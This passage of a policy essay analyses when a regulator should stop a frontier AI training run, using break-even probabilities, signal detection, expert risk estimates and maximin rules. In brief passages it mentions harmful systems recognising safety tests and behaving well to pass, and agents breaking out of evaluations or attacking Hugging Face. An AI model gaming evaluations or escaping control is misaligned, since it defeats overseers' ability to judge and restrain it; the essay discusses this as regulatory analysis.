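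The regulator would also have to carefully word the condition for lifting the ban. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI called for AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". He objects that nobody can solve alignment permanently, because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. If he is right, a ban with that condition would never end. Developers would be more likely to meet a condition that named a type of system, a use and a maximum risk.

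The mathematics supports a permanent refusal only for a narrower class of systems, those that can rewrite themselves without restriction. No general procedure could guarantee that these systems would stay safe, so a regulator who required that guarantee would have to refuse all of them permanently. The regulator would not have to ban powerful AI permanently, because it could require developers to freeze each version and submit a new safety case before replacing it, much as the robot maker's draft required a fresh check whenever the model changed. The theorem about self-modification would then no longer be the obstacle, but developers would still need evidence that each version was safe, and present methods cannot provide it for the most capable systems.

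## How likely must catastrophe be to justify stopping?

When neither side can prove its case, the regulator has to compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose, for now, that someone can also defend an estimate of the chance that the training run in the plain case ends in catastrophe. The regulator can then calculate which choice has the lower expected loss.

Let a mistaken stop cost 1 and a mistaken permission cost R, so that R is how many times worse the catastrophe would be. If the chance of catastrophe is p, permission has an expected cost of p × R. A stop has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the system would have been safe. Stopping is cheaper when p × R is greater than 1 − p, which means that

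p > 1/(1 + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the regulator should stop the system only if catastrophe is more likely than not. If R is 1,000, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 0.1%, so the regulator should stop the system even if 99.8% sure that it is safe, but permit it if 99.95% sure. This calculation does not depend on who bears the burden of proof.

### Adding imperfect tests

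A regulator can also test a system before deciding. The economist Kim Kaivanto models this in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* with signal detection theory, a statistical method for telling a signal from noise. Each system gets a test score, and a higher score is more worrying. Safe systems score 0 on average and harmful ones score d′. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

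Discriminability (d′) measures how well the tests separate safe systems from harmful ones. If d′ is 0, the tests are no better than tossing a coin. If it is 1, a randomly chosen harmful system scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one 76% of the time, and if it is 4, this happens 99.8% of the time.

The regulator stops every system that scores above a cutoff, x*. The cheapest cutoff is

x* = (1/d′) × [ln(cost of mistaken stop ÷ cost of mistaken permission) + ln(P(safe) ÷ P(harmful)) + d′²/2]

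where ln is the natural logarithm and the two P's are the chances before testing. This is the break-even rule applied after the test. At the cutoff score, the updated chance of harm is exactly 1/(1 + R).

Suppose R is 1,000, d′ is 1 and the estimated chance of harm before testing is 10%. The two logarithms are about −6.9 and 2.2 and the last term is 0.5, so the cutoff is about −4.2. Hardly any system scores that low. A typical safe system scores 0, which lowers the estimated chance of harm only to about 6%, or 60 times the break-even point. If d′ were 4, the same score would lower the estimate to about 0.004%, and the system would pass.

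| d′ | Chance of harm before testing | Cutoff x* | Safe systems stopped | Harmful systems permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −4.2 | Over 99.99% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 10% | 0.8 | 21% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 | 0.5% | 8% |

With weak tests, the regulator is left with a blanket rule that hardly depends on the scores. If it puts the chance of harm at 10% before testing, it stops nearly every system, and if it puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, it permits nearly every system. Better tests let it judge each system by its own result. At a 10% chance of harm, raising the tests' d′ from 1 to 4 cuts the expected loss from mistakes by about 70%.

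For unassurable AI, d′ is low by definition, at least for the failures that matter most. Kaivanto shows that when d′ is zero, even a small disagreement about expected costs is enough to make one group favour shutting down AI development and another favour removing every restriction. Kaivanto expects this polarisation when the public loses trust in science, and it could equally happen among people who trust science but know that the tests are poor.

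Regulators don't know d′ for catastrophic failures either. To measure it, someone would have to test systems already known to be catastrophic, and nobody has any. Suppose a regulator believes that d′ is 4 and sets the cutoff at 0.8, but harmful systems recognise the tests and behave well, which lowers the true value to 1. About 43% of the harmful systems would then pass. With R at 1,000 and a 10% chance of harm, the expected loss would be nearly 50 times that of stopping everything. A regulator that doubts its tests should therefore set a much lower cutoff than the formula gives for the claimed d′.

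### Compatible principles, infinite costs and sandboxes

Kaivanto concludes that the mild forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible because both follow from this formula. When the expected loss from wrongly stopping an activity is tiny compared with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it, the mild precautionary principle applies and the regulator should stop the activity at once (a red light). When the expected loss from wrongly stopping is far larger, the mild innovation principle applies and the regulator should allow the activity (a green light). In between, the regulator should wait and monitor (an amber light).

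Kaivanto sees weak precaution as a correction for the scientific convention of accepting a 5% rate of false alarms, however much harm a missed danger would do. If d′, a measure of how well the evidence distinguishes harmful systems from safe ones, were 1, a regulator who followed this convention would permit about 74% of harmful systems. Kaivanto argues that nobody would need a precautionary principle if scientists and policymakers all reasoned from probabilities and consequences.

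The regulator also has to say which measure it is considering, because a mistaken six-month halt does less harm than a mistaken permanent ban. Any new danger the measure creates counts against it. For example, when governments phased out refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, some replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals.

The formula fails if either cost is infinite. In Kaivanto's view, strong and super-strong precaution express values that people will not trade for anything else, which amounts to putting an infinite cost on losing them. The break-even chance is then zero, and the regulator must stop every system that has any chance of causing the loss, however good its test results. If the developer's supporters put an infinite cost on losing the benefits of AI, the regulator must permit everything. If both sides do this, the ratio of the costs is undefined, and so is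 the break-even chance.

This is a fair criticism of super-strong precaution but not of every strict rule. A regulator who follows strong precaution and accepts a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acting as if R were about a million. That gives catastrophe a very large but finite weight, and people can argue about whether it is too large.

The model also explains the appeal of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, small-scale trials of a new product that usually last about six months. The small scale limits the possible harm, which reduces R. With d′ at 1 and a 10% chance of harm, reducing R from 1,000 to 10 would raise the cutoff from −4.2 to about 0.4. The regulator would then stop about 35% of safe products and permit about 27% of harmful ones. These error rates are high, but the same weak tests would now affect the decision, and the regulator would learn more about the product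 from the trial.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit specific applications, such as an AI medical device used in a few hospitals, but not general-purpose models. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, including crime, so nobody can list the possible harms and estimate how much damage they would do. In the plain case, the system being trained might also break out of the trial, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

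Kaivanto's objection also applies to using the formula for the training run, because R would have to include harms that nobody has listed. The formula can still show what someone would have to believe about p and R to justify stopping the run.

### Where would the probability come from?

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20%, in 2023) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (10–25%). It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

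Other experts give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. At the other extreme, Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 75% if development continues at full speed.

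| Estimate | Chance | Stopping is cheaper if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example, as Gan reports it | 75% | 0.33 |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 9 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | 49 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | About 1,250 |

These estimates concern different events and periods, so they do not all contradict each other. If R is 1,000, every estimate in the table except the last would justify stopping, so the exact probability may seem to matter little.

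But these forecasts cover all AI development over years or decades, while the regulator must decide on one training run. The median expert forecast for 2050, assuming rapid progress, was 5%. If 50 training runs shared that risk equally, each would carry about a 0.1% risk, which is almost exactly the break-even point for an R of 1,000. R would change too, because stopping one run costs less than stopping them all. The probability and the costs have to refer to the same decision, but public arguments about AI risk often take them from different ones.

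*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to defend. A drug regulator knows what liver damage is and only has to find out how often a new drug causes it. But nobody can list the disasters that advanced AI might cause, and people tend to imagine future disasters by looking at past ones.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

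Having to describe every step could restrain panic as well as complacency, since a vague fear may then look less likely. But the insurers were told that the bomb had gone off and only had to estimate the damage. The regulator in the plain case needs to know how likely the system is to escape control, and underwriters have no record of similar events to estimate this from. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

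*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI models read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading lab. Each model would independently estimate the chance of specific events, such as a biological disaster, over the next one to 12 months. Regulators would act on these forecasts without waiting for tests to reveal a dangerous ability. They could check the models' record on common events, but a good record on minor incidents would be weak evidence that the models can forecast an unprecedented catastrophe. The models might also share blind spots with the systems they assess.

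Regulators also need to know how much a measure short of a full stop would reduce the danger. Gan models a rule under which a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then resumes development while keeping the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month. In one scenario, this reduces the total risk from 75% to 8%, which is still 80 times the break-even point for an R of 1,000. The result also depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

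### Can extinction have a price?

Calculating R requires putting a finite cost on human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000).

Setting R at 1,000 means assuming that a mistaken stop is fairly cheap. A life valued at $10 million equals about 118 years of output per person, so a mistaken stop would have to cost each person only about six weeks' output. If it cost a full year's output, R would be about 118 and the break-even chance would rise to about 0.8%. If it cost ten years' output, the break-even chance would be nearly 8%.

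This price counts only people who are alive now. Jones notes that future generations are easy to add mathematically, but that how much weight to give them is a difficult philosophical question. Giving them any weight increases the loss from extinction, and also the loss from a mistaken stop if the stop is permanent.

The $10 million figure is more reliable for small risks than for extinction. Someone who wants $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death implicitly values their life at $10 million, but almost nobody would sell their life for that much. Extinction is also worse than the same number of separate deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that people may reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because humanity can replace individuals through reproduction.

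Economists can compare total welfare with and without AI instead of putting a fixed dollar price on life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. An American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep using the system. As people grow richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, so at some point society should stop.

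That point depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, meaning that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, society should use the system for 40 years, accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If risk aversion is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

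Doubling the yearly risk to 2% reverses the decision. That risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, so society should stop immediately at either level of risk aversion. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration, and a regulator could not determine from the available evidence which was closer to the truth.

Growiec and Prettner find an even wider range. They assume growth of 30% a year, discount future welfare by 3% a year, and calculate the largest acceptable chance that AI causes immediate extinction. It is about 45% if risk aversion is 1, about 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. In the break-even formula, R is then about 1, about 360 and about 87,000, respectively. Economists consider all three values of risk aversion reasonable, though Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1.

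With risk aversion of 0.7 and the same growth and discount rates, the expected benefits of AI become infinite, so the calculation favors building it at any chance of extinction short of certainty. Infinite costs create the same problem in reverse. This result is a better reason to distrust the calculation than to take the gamble.

In these results, the only benefit of AI is higher consumption. Jones finds that much larger risks become acceptable if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. The case for the training run is therefore stronger if the system would probably cure diseases than if it would mainly make people richer.

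### Who counts the costs?

Even people who agree on the probabilities may disagree about R. In Jones's model, poor people would accept a larger risk of extinction than rich people, because a higher income would improve their lives more. A regulator in a rich country might therefore stop a system that many people in poorer countries would want. But this assumes poorer countries would share in the growth, which the regulator cannot guarantee.

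A company's R may be far lower than society's. Suppose R is 1,000 for society, and the company would bear a tenth of the loss from a mistaken stop but only a ten-thousandth of the loss from a catastrophe. The two losses would then be equal for the company, so if it considered only its own interests, it would go ahead at any chance of catastrophe below 50%, whereas society's break-even point is 0.1%. This is a strong argument against letting developers choose the threshold, even if they are honest and know more than anyone else about the probability.

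Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision for everyone. They think these people are unusually willing to accept existential risk, judging by their public appearances and careers. Competition could also push these leaders into a gamble they would rather avoid.

A public regulator may instead stop too readily, because people notice mistaken permissions far more than mistaken stops. For harms short of extinction, officials therefore have a reason to act as if R were higher than it is.

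Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will fight over every number in the model, but a regulator could at least publish the values it used for p, R and d′ and say who supplied them. Others could then check whether a reasonable change to one number would reverse the decision. For example, if everyone agreed that the training run carried a 1% chance of extinction, a regulator using Growiec and Prettner's calculation would permit it with risk aversion of 1 and forbid it with 1.5.

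## What if nobody can give a probability?

A regulator who cannot defend any value of p cannot use the break-even rule. Decision theorists have proposed other rules for deep uncertainty that compare only the possible outcomes. The best known are maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, and minimax regret, which Leonard Savage suggested a year later because he found Wald's rule too pessimistic. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out both and points out that decision theory does not show either to be better.

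### Two rules and one table

Suppose the regulator in the plain case can either let the company build the system or make it pause. The invented payoffs below show how good each result would be for society. Pausing an aligned system scores 60 instead of 100 because its benefits arrive late. Pausing a misaligned one scores 0 because it would have brought no benefits.

| | Aligned | Not aligned | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
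|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pause | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Under maximin, the regulator picks the choice whose worst possible payoff is highest. That payoff is −1,000 for building and 0 for pausing, so the regulator would pause.

Under minimax regret, the regulator picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a choice's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state of the world. If the system is aligned, the best payoff is 100, so pausing has a regret of 40. If it is not aligned, the best payoff is 0, so building has a regret of 1,000. Pausing has the smaller maximum regret, so the regulator again pauses.

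Neither rule depends on how likely misalignment is. A regulator who knew the probability would weigh a loss of 1,000 against a loss of 40, a ratio R of 25, and would build if the chance of misalignment was below about 3.8%.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, while minimax regret requires numbers for how much better or worse each one is. A regulator using minimax regret therefore still has to decide how bad extinction is compared with a delayed cure.

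### Which states belong in the table?

Now suppose a less careful rival may build a similar system if the company pauses. In the state where the rival would do so, building first would limit the damage to −400, while pausing would let the rival cause a catastrophe.

| | Aligned | Not aligned | Rival builds if we pause | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 | −400 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
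| Pause | 60 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 600 |

Maximin now gives a tie. In the new state the best available payoff is −400, so pausing has a regret of 600. That is less than 1,000, so a regulator using minimax regret should still pause.

If the rival's system would do slightly more damage, making the payoff −1,100, a regulator who follows maximin should build. Under minimax regret, pausing would still be better until that payoff fell below −1,400. The company's own system is as dangerous as before, and nobody has said how likely the rival is to build anything.

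A different extra state would reverse minimax regret's choice too. Suppose the state is a pandemic that only this system could stop, with payoffs of 100 for building and −1,000 for pausing. The regret of pausing would then be 1,100, so the regulator should build. People on either side can always support their choice by thinking of a disaster that only AI could prevent or that only AI could cause.

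Giving every state an equal probability makes matters worse, because the result then depends on how the states are divided. The law professor Cass Sunstein calls the assumption arbitrary in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024). In the first table, if the two states are equally likely, building averages −450 and pausing averages 30. But someone could divide "aligned" into 26 states, one for each disease that the system might cure first, and give each the same weight as "not aligned". Building would then have the higher average. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem, because repeating a column changes neither the worst payoff nor the largest regret.

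Someone still has to decide which states are realistic. Dominitz and Manski warn against leaving out states because of a belief that lacks credible support, and against including so many that the decision ignores credible information. They admit that "credible" and "realistic" are vague. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises a similar question about the proposed treaty against superintelligence. If the treaty's goal is to reduce existential risk, its supporters should explain why they focus on loss of control rather than, for instance, people using AI to make biological weapons or a slow loss of human influence. Each could be another column, and a pause might help with some more than others.

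Minimax regret also depends on which choices are available. Suppose someone proposes a joint project with the rival, with payoffs of 90, −1,100 and 50 in the three states of the second table. The best payoff in the rival state rises to 50, which raises the regret of pausing from 600 to 1,050. The largest regret is still 1,000 for building, and it is 1,100 for the joint project. Under minimax regret, the regulator should now build instead of pausing, even though the only change is the addition of an option it will not choose. This is a serious defect that maximin does not share.

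Supporters of precaution disagree about which decision rule expresses their principle. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson discusses a dying lake that iron acetate might save, at some cost to the animals that drink from it. If the lake dies anyway, adding the chemical makes the result worse, so a follower of maximin leaves the lake alone. A follower of minimax regret adds the chemical, because letting the lake die when it could have been saved would be the larger regret. Hansson considers maximin the precautionary rule, since precaution means avoiding the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. If Hansson is right, precaution requires building the AI when the rival's payoff is −1,100.

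### When is maximin reasonable?

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and Stephen Gardiner turned those circumstances into conditions for a precautionary principle. The principle applies only when decision makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the safe minimum, and would face unacceptable worst outcomes from the options they reject. Gardiner also considers only realistic outcomes.

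Gardiner's illustration, which Sunstein quotes, is a choice between two gambles. One either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 is clearly not worth the chance of being shot.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, disputes that these conditions capture what precaution is. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. The conditions are still a useful test of whether maximin suits a particular decision.

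Advanced AI easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since the worst possible outcome is human extinction. But the worst outcome of the cautious option must also be acceptable. In the first table, the worst outcome of pausing is 0, but in the second it is −1,000. Gardiner's argument for maximin therefore works only if a pause would prevent the catastrophe, which depends partly on what rivals would do.

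The most disputed condition is that there is little to gain. Sunstein points out that if removing a danger means giving up almost nothing, the advice to remove it is trivial, and real disputes are seldom like that. He expects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Whether the first table meets the condition depends on whether the 40 points lost by pausing count as "little".

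Growiec and Prettner's calculations show how much this depends on what people value. If risk aversion is above 1, welfare from consumption has a ceiling, so even enormous growth adds a limited amount and society should accept almost no risk of extinction. That is close to Gardiner's condition in economic terms. At 1 or below, there is no ceiling and the condition fails. They also find that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because it gives more weight to the growth that would follow if all went well.

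Someone with a fatal illness has a different reason to reject the condition, because their safe minimum is an early death. The length of the pause also matters. Most people could say they care little about a two-year delay in the benefits, but far fewer could say they care little about never getting them.

Jonathan Aldred offers a way to keep the condition even when the gains are large. He reads "caring little" for the gains as meaning only that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would say extinction is one of them. But a regulator who took this literally could never accept a realistic chance of extinction from anything, whatever the benefits, which brings back the problem of infinite costs.

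### Do expert estimates count as probabilities?

Experts do give probabilities, but they disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

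Individual experts disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In the paper's survey, the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn about it.

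Kauk also asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. A regulator who consulted several models might mistake these similar answers for a consensus. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters.

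In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI existential risk, because there are no past data to calibrate them. A forecaster without such data might still rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining a physical model with records of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which people normally trust only when the forecaster has a good track record.

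A forecaster's good track record is little evidence that their estimates for very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting this flaw. So even an excellent forecaster could say 1% when the true probability is thousands of times lower, and nobody could tell.

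In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on other questions) gave 0.38%. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that experts have a basis for their numbers. They can estimate the chances that someone builds AI more capable than people, that it is misaligned, and that it then destroys humanity, and multiply these chances together. Each step has some precedent. Machines already outperform people at many tasks, AI systems have pursued goals that their makers did not intend, and more capable species have often driven others to extinction.

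These precedents are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but they do not give a usable probability. If each of the three chances lies somewhere between 20% and 80%, their product lies between 0.8% and 51%. The regulator in the first table should build at the low end and pause at the high end.

The estimates are probabilities that express how strongly people believe something, and they aren't based on measurements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes most of the uncertainty to missing knowledge about AI systems. It says the uncertainty will probably last as long as developers build these systems as they do now, although working through detailed scenarios could reduce it. Gardiner's condition about probabilities is therefore largely met, because it applies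 when estimates are extremely insecure as well as when they are impossible to make.

Regulators could still use a range of probabilities. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, criticises researchers who make exact predictions from strong assumptions they cannot support, and recommends reporting the bounds that follow from weaker, more credible ones. Sunstein calls this situation bounded uncertainty, and thinks it is much more common in regulation than having no idea at all. If everyone accepted that the chance of misalignment was between 5% and 50%, the regulator in the first table should pause, because the whole range is above the 3.8% threshold. A range of 1% to 50% would not settle the decision, because part of it is below the threshold.

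### Should a tiny risk decide everything?

The economist John Harsanyi made the classic objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Suppose you live in New York and can have either a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago. The plane might crash, so under maximin you must take the bad job, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the other one. You could never cross a street either. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely event govern a decision, and believed that maximin gives sensible advice only where expected utility would give much the same.

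The objection applies to the first table. If the chance of misalignment were really 0.1%, the expected payoff would be about 99 for building and about 60 for pausing, but someone following maximin would still pause.

Gardiner's defenders reply that only realistic outcomes count. This excludes far-fetched fears, but it does not answer Harsanyi's example, because a plane crash is a realistic outcome. Sunstein has a better reply. He says maximin is meant for people who do not know the odds, and airline passengers know that theirs are very good. Harsanyi would probably have answered that a rational person can always form a subjective probability. The disagreement is then about whether a guess that nobody can check should count as much as accident statistics.

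It is also unclear how to test whether an outcome is realistic. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that any plausibility threshold needs numbers. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not. Regulators who have such numbers might as well use them in a full cost-benefit analysis.

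Phillips-Robins is right that the threshold should depend on the stakes. But it takes less knowledge to see that a threat's probability is above a low threshold than to estimate it, just as you can be sure that a stranger is over 18 without knowing their age. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging a hypothesis's plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and fit with other knowledge. Loss of control over AI is fairly plausible by these criteria, since agents have already broken out of evaluations and there is a credible account of how more capable ones could do something worse. The hypothesis of a pandemic that only one particular AI system could stop is much harder to support.

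### Maximin or cost-benefit analysis?

Tokson thinks maximin suits AI regulation because the technology's future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He reports that a majority in one survey put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. That majority depends on how the question was worded, since the median answer to the question Kauk repeated was only 5%. But Tokson's argument requires only a nontrivial risk, and 5% is far from trivial.

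The larger difficulty is that maximin gives no weight to making a catastrophe less likely. Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and called it a small step in the right direction. Under strict maximin, however, the bill would be no better than doing nothing, because a model that met every requirement might still turn out to be catastrophic, and the worst payoff would remain −1,000. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics, where many policies reduce the danger but none removes it. To prefer the bill to doing nothing, Tokson has to give some weight to reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

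Phillips-Robins rejects maximin and calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers, because they have to choose and every choice implies a judgment about probabilities. Someone who permits the system in the first table, for example, is acting as if the chance of misalignment were below 3.8%. Since policymakers rely on probabilities anyway, Phillips-Robins wants them to state the numbers and improve them through quantified cost-benefit analysis.

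Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this eliminates uncertainty. Someone could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may have no idea of the real odds. The implied probability describes the decision and is not evidence about the world. Publishing it would still be useful, because others could then ask the regulator why it was so confident that the chance was below 3.8%.

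Phillips-Robins does not fully trust the numbers either, because a tiny, uncertain chance of an immense loss can dominate the calculation. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator might create a strange form of matter that would collapse the Earth. A calculation that placed a high enough value on human survival would have justified banning accelerators for that reason alone. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to add a convincing argument in words whenever a result depends on such figures. For AI, this could be an account of how a system might escape control, which is close to the credible mechanism that Gardiner's realism condition requires.

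Sunstein's position lies between Tokson's and Phillips-Robins's. He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring benefits of $2 billion a year or, at worst, a loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which would be foolish if society can easily afford to lose $10 million. He also imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate each one, it might have no money left for dangers that are less terrible but almost certain.

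Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. He does not claim that rationality requires them. He thinks that no simple rule works in the hardest cases and somebody has to make a judgement. This fits the tables above, where small changes to the entries reversed the result of every rule.

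### Rules that put survival first

In 2006, Martin Peterson proved that several precise versions of the precautionary principle, which give priority to avoiding catastrophe, contradict other plausible requirements of rational choice. Critics objected that he had assumed people could always compare likelihoods and values, which they often cannot do in the cases precaution is meant for. Stewart (2024) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the contradictions remain without those assumptions.

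A rule that treats two plans as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to lead to catastrophe is wrong. If one of the plans is also more likely to produce a cure, it is obviously better. A supporter of precaution can easily fix the rule by using the benefits to break ties.

The other contradiction is more serious. Suppose a rule rejects any option that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe, as long as neither chance is negligible. It cannot allow any exceptions. If the chance of catastrophe were 3% with the system and 1% without it, and the rule counted that difference as sufficient, the regulator would have to refuse the system even if it would also end all disease and poverty. Some people will accept this result, but those who don't cannot avoid it by appealing to deep uncertainty.

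Stewart suggests weighing benefits against risks first and applying precaution afterwards. The regulator starts with every probability it considers permissible, and keeps each option that has the highest expected payoff under at least one of them. If more than one option is left, it uses a cautious rule such as maximin to choose between them.

In the first table, suppose the permissible chances of misalignment run from 1% to 20%. Building is better at 1% and pausing is better at 20%, so both options remain, and the regulator uses maximin to choose between them and pauses. If the range ran only from 0.01% to 1%, building would be better throughout, and the regulator would build without using maximin. For the same reason, Harsanyi's job-seeker could fly to Chicago. This is a more reasonable form of precaution than maximin alone, because a tiny risk no longer determines the choice by itself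 and the regulator does not have to pretend to know an exact probability.

The regulator still has to justify the range and decide which states to consider. If the rival belongs in the table with a payoff of −1,100, and both options pass the first step, the cautious choice in the second step is to build.

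## What does stopping cost, and can precaution forbid itself?

A regulator who bans the training run in the plain case also risks harm that nobody can rule out, because the system might have stopped a pandemic or a rival might build something worse. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) calls the precautionary principle incoherent because there are risks on all sides, including those that precautions create. A rule against every step that might do serious harm would forbid both the training run and the ban.

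Sunstein (2003) rejected strong precaution because "it leads in no direction at all". The objection doesn't apply to weak precaution, which only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for delaying protection. The objection is strongest against super-strong precaution, because nobody could prove that a ban itself would do no harm.

A supporter might answer that the Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, and that a ban is not an activity. This argument favors a ban, but it doesn't explain why a death from an AI system should count for more than a death from a disease the system would have cured. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, someone who has read a lot about AI takeover may notice only the danger of building AI and overlook the danger of waiting, while someone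 with a dying parent may do the opposite.

### Three ways to repair the rule

Supporters can restrict the rule to catastrophic and irreversible harm, so that lost profits no longer count against a ban. Because every death is irreversible, the rule has to mean harm from which humanity as a whole could not recover. A ban could still cause such harm, for instance by leaving the world defenceless against some other catastrophe, but most of the rule's conflict with itself disappears. The drawback is that the regulator must ignore any number of ordinary deaths.

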